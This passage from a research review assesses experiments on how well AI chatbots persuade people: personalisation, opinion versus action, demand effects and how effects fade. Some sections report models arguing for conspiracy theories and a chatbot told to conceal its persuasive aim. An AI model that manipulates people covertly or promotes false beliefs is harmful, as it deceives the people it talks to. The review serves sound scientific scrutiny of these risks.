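This result is compatible with the corrected debate result. If opinions have a standard deviation of 14 points after adjusting for where people started, an odds ratio of 1.49 corresponds to a gain of about 3 points, with an interval from just below 0 to about 6. That interval includes a true gain of 0.43 points. Detecting a gain that small reliably would take about 16,600 people with personalisation and as many without. In the debates, GPT-4 had personal facts on 150 people and none on another 150.

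Argyle and colleagues tested static messages tailored to the recipient's age, religion, income, occupation, party and several other characteristics, which they told GPT-4 to use without mentioning. These messages did about as well as generic ones. The experiments can't show whether personalisation makes conversation more persuasive, because they included no persuasive conversation without this information. Noels and colleagues summarise a similar experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, in which GPT-4's political messages were persuasive but the targeted versions were not necessarily better than good generic ones.

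Personalisation can look powerful when a study has no unpersonalised group for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which every participant received personalised answers from a chatbot. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when a fourth experiment added a group without it, the advantage apparently disappeared.

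Outside politics, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared a personalised chatbot, an ordinary chatbot and a static statement about climate change and plastic. Among the 1,129 people in the final sample, neither chatbot did appreciably better than the statement on most measures of environmental belief, intention and behaviour. The ordinary chatbot raised scores for sustainable consumption slightly (0.066, *p* = .034), while the personalised one produced a smaller, non-significant increase (0.039, *p* = .209). The difference between the two chatbots is smaller than its margin of error. Personalisation helped with one strategy, in which the chatbot asked people to imagine their future selves, but the study tested so many outcomes and strategies that one or two such results would be likely by chance.

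The personalised chatbot also had less time to persuade. Both chatbots had five rounds, but the personalised one spent the first two asking about things like age, hobbies and views on climate change. The study therefore tested whether personal information is worth the time it takes to collect, and on this evidence it was not. (Larger effects reported elsewhere in the paper come from analyses that combine these people with participants simulated by a language model, whose answers changed much more.)

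| Study | Information | Format | Gain over the same model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | Static | Rating: 0.31 standard deviations for Rome (0.08 to 0.53), 0.12 for trainers (−0.11 to 0.35) |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | Debate | Odds: +48.7% (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Mostly conversation | +0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |
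| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and political views | Static | No clear gain |
| Doudkin and colleagues | Answers to personal questions | Conversation | No clear gain |

### Ratings of messages and changes of opinion

The clearest gains come from studies that asked people to judge messages. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, 440 people, and then another 804, rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. They rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its appeal to openness, a personality trait, was close to their own level of openness. These ratings measured perceived persuasiveness, so they don't show that anyone's political views changed.

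When Matz and colleagues showed each of 320 people only one version of each message, matched versions scored higher for effectiveness, by 0.25 standard deviations for the iPhone message and 0.23 for a speech on climate change. The effects on how much people would pay or donate were 0.04 and 0.08, neither significant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations about charity, where changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

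The choice of outcome is only part of the explanation. The personalised advertisement for Rome raised both its rating and the price people said they would pay, and the charity appeals involved real money, though only ten cents. The studies that used ratings also tended to tailor messages to personality traits and to test consumer products, while the studies of opinion used demographics and political subjects. No experiment has separately varied the outcome, the information used for personalisation and the subject.

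### How much the information reveals

Personal information helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose a campaign for a congestion charge has two arguments and an audience split evenly between left and right. Knowing each person's politics helps the campaign choose an argument only if the two groups respond best to different ones.

| Argument | Effect on the left | Effect on the right | Average |
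|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 6 pp | 5 pp | 5.5 pp |
| Faster journeys | 4 pp | 6 pp | 5 pp |

The campaign could send the argument about cleaner air to everyone and move them 5.5 points on average. If it sent each side its better argument, it would move everyone 6 points. The gain from targeting is the difference between the two:

gain = average effect of each group's best argument − average effect of the best single argument = 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 pp

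If cleaner air were the better argument for both sides, a campaign would gain nothing from personalising its message, however accurately it could identify which side each person was on. Hackenburg and colleagues found something close to this.

So far, personalisation has not had larger effects in studies that gave the model more information about people, although richer information could reveal differences that party and age do not. The debate study supplied the fewest facts and has the largest estimate for political opinion. The study of 707 positions gave the model people's own reasons for their views and found a much smaller gain. The debate result is too uncertain to show that less information works better, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that more detail would have increased the weaker effects.

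The model also has to use the information well. Salvi and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 personal facts made no meaningful difference to the style of its arguments. They suspect that any benefit came from which issues it chose to raise. When Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to tailor a message to several personality traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of one message for a whole person, so they used a single trait. Newer models may be better at this. Argyle and colleagues do not rule out that some hard-to-obtain fact would make more difference than the ones they used.

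### What a conversation already supplies

People reveal a good deal about themselves when they discuss politics. A model without a profile of someone can learn within two turns that they oppose a policy because of its cost, and having a profile may then add nothing new. If this is why personalisation adds so little to the persuasive effect of conversations, it should add more to that of static messages, where the model can't learn anything from the recipient.

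Tailoring static political messages brought no clear gain in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues or in the one by Hackenburg and Margetts. A profile may still be less useful when a conversation reveals the same information, but this overlap can't be the whole explanation, because static messages involve no conversation.

A profile may have helped GPT-4 more in these debates than it would in an ordinary conversation. Software assigned each participant a side at random, so what people wrote often did not reflect what they believed. The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three stages. GPT-4 therefore had little chance to learn its opponent's real views, and the six facts in the profile might have helped make up for that.

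A direct test would randomise both format and access to personal information, then compare the gain from personalisation in each format. Hackenburg and colleagues varied both, but their larger group of static-message readers had only about 1,500 people, half of whom received personalised messages. With a group that size, they could reliably detect only gains of about 2 points or more, several times the gain they found overall.

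### Five days with a model that remembers

All of these experiments supplied personal information at one moment. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, followed people for longer. In it, 992 participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The team randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- a model that kept nothing from one day to the next
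- a model that received summaries of the person's earlier conversations
- a model that received a profile based on a long questionnaire, which covered personality, life events, hobbies and other personal matters

People's attitudes changed over the five days in every group. Their sense of closeness to the model rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more willing to take its advice. Since everyone talked to a model, the study can't show how much of this change came from the conversations and how much from other causes, such as getting used to the daily questions.

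Personalisation itself added little. Participants clearly noticed it, but it did not make them feel closer to the model or find it more useful. The number of personal details participants disclosed rose faster when the model had a memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. Over the whole study, participants whose model had a memory averaged 3.3 details per conversation against 3.0, a difference just short of statistical significance.

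After the first session, people with either personalised model were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The paper suggests that they may have found it intrusive for a model to have so much information about them. That can't explain the result in the memory group, because the model's memory was still empty on the first day. A more likely cause is the extra instructions both personalised models had on how to tailor their replies. The gap between the questionnaire group and the ordinary-model group narrowed by about half over the next four sessions.

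None of this measures persuasion as the political experiments did. The model gave advice but had no assigned position to argue for, and nobody measured opinions on an issue before and after. The closest thing to a test of influence was a final task in which the AI suggested new uses for a household object. People whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the ordinary group did (*p* = .027, in an exploratory analysis), but no more of its impossible ones.

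In the trial by Kirk and colleagues that the paper cites, some chatbots could also use earlier chats. This made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think of AI as conscious. It did not make the chatbot more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health. The trial did not test whether people are easier to persuade when they see a chatbot this way.

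### Information that accumulates

A model can get some personal information without a long relationship with the user. When Matz and colleagues measured people's personalities again after at least six months, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.85 to 0.91. One questionnaire captures most of what a model could use about someone's personality, so a single session can test the value of that information reasonably well.

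Months of ordinary use produce a different kind of record, which might include what someone is worried about this month, whom they trust, and which explanations they accepted or rejected. A model could use this record to choose the kind of argument that had worked on that person before. By the calculation above, targeting gains most when people differ in what persuades them, and their past reactions are more direct evidence of those differences than age or party. The record may also grow faster if people disclose more to a model that remembers. Participants in a one-session study have no such history, and five days provide very little. The average participant in the memory group of *Tailored to you* gave 3.3 details per conversation, or about 17 in total.

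To test the value of a long record, researchers could let people use a chatbot for their own purposes for several months and then have it argue for a policy. The chatbot would have the full record for one group, only a questionnaire profile for the second, and no personal information for the third. Detecting a gain of 1 percentage point would require about 3,100 people in each group, three times as many as in the whole five-day study.

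## Opinion ratings compared with actions

Conversations with language models have led people to sign petitions and give away money, as well as to change the opinions they report. But the instructions that change opinions most don't seem to produce the most action. Most of the evidence on format, subject matter and personalisation comes from opinion ratings, so it may be a poor guide to what makes a model good at getting people to act.

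### Four kinds of outcome

Persuasion experiments measure different outcomes, some closer to actual behaviour than others. This table lists the outcomes from furthest to closest and shows how many of the twelve estimates pooled by Hölbling and colleagues used each one.

| Outcome | Typical question | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the message | How convincing is this message? | 2 |
| Rating of one's own agreement | Do you support this policy? | 8 |
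| Stated intention | Do you plan to do this? | 1 |
| Act with a small cost | Will you give up part of your bonus? | 1 |

When a study reported more than one suitable outcome, the team chose intentions or compliance over ratings of the message. It classed only one estimate as behaviour, which was compliance in the quiz experiment. Quiz takers could lose money by following bad advice, but picking an answer on a screen is still very different from voting or donating. The finding that models and people are about equally persuasive therefore applies mostly to changes in reported opinions.

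### Why ratings of a message mislead

Campaign designers often choose between drafts by perceived message effectiveness, meaning how effective a test audience rates each one. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) supported this practice in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes.

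A designer needs to compare messages, but that correlation is calculated across people. Suppose a clinic tests two leaflets, one with a moving story and one with a plain list of appointment times. It splits each leaflet's readers into two halves by how impressed they were.

| Leaflet | Less impressed half | More impressed half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Rating 5, 10% book | Rating 7, 20% book | Rating 6, 15% book |
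| Appointment times | Rating 3, 15% book | Rating 5, 25% book | Rating 4, 20% book |

For both leaflets, readers who gave higher ratings were more likely to book. Across the four groups, the correlation between ratings and bookings is 0.32. But a clinic that chose the leaflet with the higher rating would choose the story, which led to fewer bookings.

A 2018 review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe covered 151 pairs of messages. The message with the higher rating was the more persuasive one in 58 percent of pairs, which was not significantly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. With 151 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could be as high as 66 percent.

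A later trial of anti-vaping advertisements, reported by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, was more favourable to ratings. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the advertisements that people found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. One trial on one subject doesn't outweigh a review of 151 pairs, but it suggests that ratings may predict effects better for some kinds of message than for others.

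### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured opinions and actions in the same conversations. The experiments ran in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 UK adults. Some participants talked for about seven minutes to a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. A comparison group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

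The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation behind the petition 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to let it keep money they had raised instead of switching the money to another charity.

Opinions moved less than actions. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. That is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the model asked for a signature, which people who already agreed with the petition could give without changing their minds.

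The team then asked whether the model versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instruction to make 15 versions. Their effects on support and on signing were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05). The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was again small (*r* = 0.18).

Similarly, support for the petition rose more where participants said they had learned more (*r* = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but signing did not follow this pattern (*r* = −0.15 and −0.16).

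The correlations between opinion and action are based on so few versions that a moderate positive relationship could easily go undetected. With 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight versions, the interval around 0.18 runs from −0.6 to 0.8.

Comparing instructions directly gives stronger evidence that the ones that change opinions most don't necessarily raise signing most. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount with both (12 and 13 points). In the second, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing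 by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the other strategies raised it by 23.7.

The team's explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Two strategies can therefore rank in opposite orders on opinion change and signatures, for example in a hypothetical audience of half supporters and half doubters.

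| Strategy | Change in agreement | Extra signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Supporters +2, doubters +12, **average +7** | Supporters +16 pp, doubters +8 pp, **average +12 pp** |
| Planning | Supporters +2, doubters +4, **average +3** | Supporters +34 pp, doubters +6 pp, **average +20 pp** |

Facts change opinions more than planning does because they sway the doubters, but most doubters still don't sign. Planning produces more signatures because the supporters already agreed and only needed a push to act. A researcher who measured only opinions would choose facts and get 8 fewer signatures for every 100 people.

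The number of factual claims in a conversation predicts how far it moves opinions, but a campaign that wants its existing supporters to act may gain little from a model that makes 37 claims instead of 12. Results for beliefs and actions also differed in the DeepMind experiments, where finance clearly came first for beliefs but not for actions.

An older and much larger body of research suggests the opposite. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), O'Keefe compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within 317 studies of 22 message variations. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for all three outcomes. Hackenburg's team cites this paper among the evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, although its main finding is that they usually do.

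Both results could be right. Several of the eight strategies, such as planning or building up from small commitments to larger ones, are meant to turn agreement into action. If most of O'Keefe's message variations were different ways of making a case, the ones that changed opinions more could well have changed actions more too. Opinion ratings would then be a reasonable guide for comparing two arguments, but a poor one for comparing an argument with a request to act.

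### Giving away a bonus

The last experiment in the expert-persuader study measured donations, and Hackenburg and colleagues designed it with the petition results in mind. Its 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser or to a model discussing a neutral topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

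| Persuader | Increase in share of the £1 bonus donated | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | +6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Each point equals one penny, so the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors.

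The team chose the AI's strategy because it had been effective at changing behaviour. In the study's opinion experiments the model presented facts about the issue, but here it explained what an individual donation would achieve. Both strategies rely on information, so the petition results don't mean that facts can't prompt people to act. The subject of the facts may matter more.

The result also shows that opinions and actions can agree. The AI beat canvassers from the same firm by 5.9 points in a separate experiment on opinions, and by 14.7 points of the bonus here. The opinion result would have correctly predicted which persuader raised more money, though the comparison is loose because the model had different instructions in the two experiments.

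The size of the effect is harder to generalise to ordinary fundraising. In the first petition experiment, the same research group found that bonus giving rose by only 4.9 points. The model in that experiment spent the conversation asking for a signature, the bonus varied from 50 pence to £4, and the money went to campaign groups as well as large charities. A direct request to donate, a familiar charity and a strategy built around donating could each explain part of the difference.

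Donating from a study bonus is a real act, because participants end up with less money, but it is unusually easy. They have only just received the money, can lose at most £1, and don't need to find a bank card. A fundraiser who asks for £10 a month doesn't have these advantages. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the AI was the more effective of the two persuaders than of how much money it would raise elsewhere. Neither persuader had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation about four and a half months later.

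The canvassers were also typing, although their experience came from talking to people, so their 6.6 points may be a poor guide to how well they would do on a doorstep.

Researchers have also measured what people choose when shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted how often people picked sponsored products. People would have picked them 20 percent of the time by choosing at random. They did so 61.2 percent of the time when a chatbot tried to persuade them to, and 22.4 percent of the time in the least effective of the three conditions. This is a very large effect, but choosing one product over another is a much smaller sacrifice than giving money away.

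### Believing a conspiracy theory and posting about it

Persuasion can also change what people tell others. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it.

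In the first experiment, the team used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. These are changes from before to after the conversation, because the team relied on earlier studies in which a neutral chat left such beliefs almost unchanged. Participants rated the arguments for the theory slightly higher than those against it (4.11 to 3.84 out of 5), although both kinds of conversation moved belief by about the same amount.

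The effect on belief depended partly on what the model was allowed to say. Told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for it but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against it. A correction straight after the first experiment's conversations reversed the rise and left people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, added a test of public expression. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. The team counted a post as shared if the rating was above 50 out of 100.

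| Conversation | Change in people who would share a post supporting the theory |
|---|---|
| Against the theory, all models | −23.9 pp |
| For the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 pp |
| For the theory, Grok 4 | +8.5 pp |
| For the theory, Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 pp |
| For the theory, GPT-5.2 | −20.8 pp |

None of the three increases was statistically significant, even though those models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theory, so it is a separate case. Conversations against the theory also made people 22.2 points more likely to share a post opposing it.

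Arguing against the theories had 28 times the effect of arguing for them on a measure that combines what a post said with how likely the person was to share it. Most of that ratio comes from GPT-5.2's refusals. In conversations where the model followed instructions, the ratio was about three, which better reflects how people respond.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false could damage their reputation. This fits their finding that the difference in sharing remained among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's side. Someone can leave a conversation half-believing a theory and still have learned that posting about it might be embarrassing. But nobody published anything, so this counts as a stated intention in the ordering above. People who post under a false name, or among friends who share the theory, might be less cautious.

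### Saying what the researcher wants to hear

A participant who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for a policy can probably guess what the study is about. If participants then say they agree because they want to be helpful, their ratings reflect politeness rather than persuasion. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by *g* = 0.21, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate shift away from the hypothesis to a large shift towards it.

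Stronger cues about the experimenter's hypothesis have larger effects. In 11 standard economic tasks, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) found in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* that weak cues moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. According to *More experimenter demand effects*, a World Bank blog post about the study, the weak cues only told participants the hypothesis, and the figure for strong cues was 0.6.

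If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a demand effect of 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations is about 3 to 5 points. That could not explain a 13-point change of opinion, but it could explain all of the 0.15-standard-deviation rise in support for the petitions. Comparisons between persuaders are less vulnerable to demand effects than comparisons with a neutral chat, because people who talk to a canvasser and people who talk to a model can both guess which answer would please the researcher.

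Some survey research finds no demand effect. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers expected did not alter the results. A post on a statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a possible explanation from a researcher named Sood: people may have been too inattentive to pick up the hint. If so, the finding may not apply to chatbot studies, where participants have to read and reply for several minutes and so have a better chance of working out the purpose.

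In the most relevant test, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. All of them knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. Some also saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim.

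| What people saw | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | +12.6 points |
| AI label | +13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | +6.3 points |

Telling people which opinion the chatbot was meant to produce halved the effect. If they had been reporting agreement to please the researchers, the effect should have risen or stayed the same. The test isn't perfect, because people who see a prominent warning may guess that the researchers hope to see resistance, and some of the fall could come from their trying to provide it. Even so, simple compliance is a poor explanation for the 12.6 points.

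Costello's team also argues that demand should have been equally strong for beliefs and for posts, yet the conversations in favour of conspiracy theories changed only the beliefs. But a participant might readily move a slider to please a researcher and still not write a post supporting a conspiracy theory, because writing one could feel humiliating.

The expert-persuader team points out that some of the effects it found on opinion were still detectable months later, when people had little reason to keep giving a polite answer. This is a better argument, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasted.

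Asking for opinions both before and after a conversation could add to the problem by drawing attention to the change, or it could reduce the measured effect if people want to seem consistent. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, the evidence usually cited to ease these concerns comes from only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers.

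Demand effects can also influence actions, since a participant may donate because the study so obviously invites it. The closest test is *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), which had 2,254 participants from Prolific, the platform also used for the petition and donation studies. One of its tasks was a dictator game, in which a person decides how much money to share with somebody else. Telling participants the hypothesis did not change how they behaved. In a review of the wider evidence, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) likewise conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design can usually deal with it.

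## One exposure compared with many, and how effects fade

A single conversation with a language model can have a small effect on political opinions ten months later, but most of the immediate effect fades by then, and much of that fading seems to happen within the first month. Researchers know far less about what a second or third conversation on the same issue would add, and measuring how long the effect of one conversation lasts does not answer that question.

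### How much of one exposure remains

To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers question the same people again weeks or months later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains:

retention = effect at the later measurement ÷ immediate effect

An effect of 10 percentage points that falls to 4 has a retention of 40 percent. The later measurement needs a comparison group too.

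Two large political studies by Hackenburg's group followed people for one month and a median of ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, tracked moral judgements for two weeks.

| Study and outcome | Interval | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retention | Missing at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
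| Study of 707 positions, GPT-4o | 1 month | about 9 pp | about 3 pp | 36–42% | Analysis of returners only |
| Expert-persuader study, AI | Median 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% | 31% |
| Expert-persuader study, human persuaders | Median 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% | 31% |
| Expert-persuader study, AI's lead over canvassers in donations | About 4.5 months | 14.7 pp | 1.4 pp (−2.2 to 5.0) | Not distinguishable from 0 | — |
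| Teng and colleagues, more lenient moral ratings | 2 weeks | 0.50 points on a 9-point scale | 0.67 points | 134% | 11% |

In the study of 707 positions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that after a month, 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another. They compared only people who answered both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the decline.

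In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert-persuader study to take part in a follow-up. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again, five to ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect was still statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, but it reused the statistical models it had preregistered for the main experiments.

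Almost a third of the participants did not return, which could distort the result if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI remained more persuasive in two further checks for this problem. These checks support the gap between AI and human persuaders more strongly than they support the figure of 1.9 points, which depends on the group that had the neutral chat.

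Together, the two studies suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 40 percent remains after one month and 14 percent after ten, people would lose 60 percent of the effect in the first month and then about 11 percent of what is left each month. If the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate, only about 0.001 points of the original 12.9 would have been left after ten months. The actual figure was 1.9 points. The studies used different models and issues, so these rates are only a rough guide.

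### Whether AI's effects last longer

The retention figures of 14 percent for AI and 5 percent for human persuaders suggest that AI's effects last longer, but the difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect corresponds to retention of 3 to 26 percent, and human persuaders could also have retained up to 26 percent. If both had retained 14 percent, the AI's original lead of 5.6 points would have shrunk to 0.8. The measured lead was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4, which includes 0.8, so the data are consistent with equal retention. The AI's effect may have remained detectable simply because it was larger to begin with.

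The same caution applies to comparisons between conversation and static messages. In the study of 707 positions, about half of the static message's effect remained after a month, a larger share than for conversation, so conversation's advantage dropped from 2.94 points to 0.17. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the extra persuasion from conversation is especially short-lived. The margin of error on the advantage was 1.5 points at the first measurement and is unlikely to have been smaller a month later, when fewer people answered. If the advantage had faded at the same rate as everything else, about 1.1 points would have remained, and the study could not have distinguished that from 0.17.

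### Donations, conspiracy theories and confidence

In the follow-up of the donation experiment, the AI's lead over the professional canvassers was no longer detectable, and the interval around the estimate rules out more than about a third of it remaining. However, people were making a new decision, and some who had already given may have felt they had done their share. The charity also kept the money from the first round. How quickly the effect fades matters little if a persuader needs someone to act only once, straight after the conversation.

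Persuasion may last longer for other kinds of belief. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted through two months of follow-up. This may be because people rarely hear a conspiracy theory defended again after learning a fact that undermines it, whereas they probably hear both sides of a housing policy many times.

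*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment on people's confidence in their political views. The 1,968 participants talked to GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their existing view, tried to weaken it or discussed something non-political. GPT-4 succeeded in making people less confident but not more confident, and the loss of confidence lasted for up to 21 days. Someone can become less sure of an opinion without changing sides, so a follow-up that measures only agreement could miss part of the lasting effect.

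### A moral-judgement study in which the effect seemed to grow

Teng and colleagues report, on weak evidence, that their chatbot's effect was larger two weeks after the conversation than immediately after it. If they are right, people kept moving towards the chatbot's position without further persuasion.

The study took place at the University of Hong Kong with 53 participants, 47 of whom answered the follow-up. Each person rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating an act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

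When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but only 26 people were in that comparison. The two-week ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones in either case. The claim that the effect grew is based on larger values of Cohen's *d*, not on a test that shows growth.

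The team also calculated a persuasion index, which expresses each change as a share of the first rating. Over two weeks, the index rose from 0.087 to 0.158 for the acts that people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot, and from −0.020 to 0.030 for the other acts. The gap therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the evidence for it became weaker (*p* < .001 at first, *p* = .043 after two weeks).

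The index also scores the two conditions differently. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them (regression to the mean). A drift from 8 to 7 scores 0.125 if the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, but −0.125 if the person only talked about cats and dogs. A drift from 3 to 4 scores as positive in both conditions. Drift towards the middle therefore always raises the index for the persuasive chatbot, but partly cancels out for the neutral one.

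Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the comparison acts that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings fell significantly between the immediate and two-week measurements, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not. The team takes this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the comparison ratings moved closer to the lowered ones, so the persuasive effect shrank in the direction with the most data.

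The index results also exclude two participants whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 5 percent of scores are that far out, so this rule would typically remove two or three of 53 people even if nobody had answered unusually. With a *p*-value of .043 and so few participants, the significance of the two-week result could depend on this exclusion. The study is reasonable evidence that five minutes of conversation can shift moral ratings and that some of the shift can last two weeks, but not that the shift grows.

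The team suggests that AI's influence may last longer than ordinary social influence, citing an earlier finding that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. The expert-persuader study is a better test because it tracked the effects of AI and human persuaders in the same experiment. It could not establish a difference in how much of the effect remained.

### What a second and third exposure could do

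Suppose a conversation moves people 10 points and 40 percent of any effect survives to the next month. If people have one such conversation each month, the effect after each is:

new effect = 0.4 × previous effect + what the new conversation adds

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect remains by the next one, the effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 0.4 × 10 + 10 = 14 after the second and 0.4 × 14 + 10 = 15.6 after the third. It approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7, where the 10 points gained in each conversation are lost before the next. If each conversation instead adds half as much as the one before, the effect is 10, then 9, then 6.1, and it eventually falls towards zero even though the conversations continue.

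The table adds three more possibilities. All figures are in percentage points.

| What happens | Assumption | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Each conversation adds 10; 40% survives each month | 10 | 14 | 15.6 |
| Growing trust | Each adds 20% more than the last | 10 | 16 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement | 60% survives after the second conversation | 10 | 14 | 18.4 |
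| Habituation or growing suspicion | Each adds half as much as the last | 10 | 9 | 6.1 |
| Counterarguments from others | 20% survives after the second conversation | 10 | 14 | 12.8 |

A single-exposure study would find an immediate effect of 10 points in every row. A follow-up after a month would not distinguish the rows either, because it would find an effect of 4 points in each.

The total also depends on how the effect fades after the first month. The example assumes that people lose 60 percent of the remaining effect every month, but the follow-ups suggest that they lose much less after the first month. With the rates estimated above, and 10 points from every conversation, 12 monthly conversations would produce an effect of about 36 points instead of 16.7, because the small remainder from each conversation would last long enough to add up.

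This calculation is not a forecast, because people who have already moved 20 or 30 points have less room to move further, and a model may use its best arguments first. Kalla also found no such accumulation in the eight-week experiment, though its arguments were covert.

### Why later exposures might differ from the first

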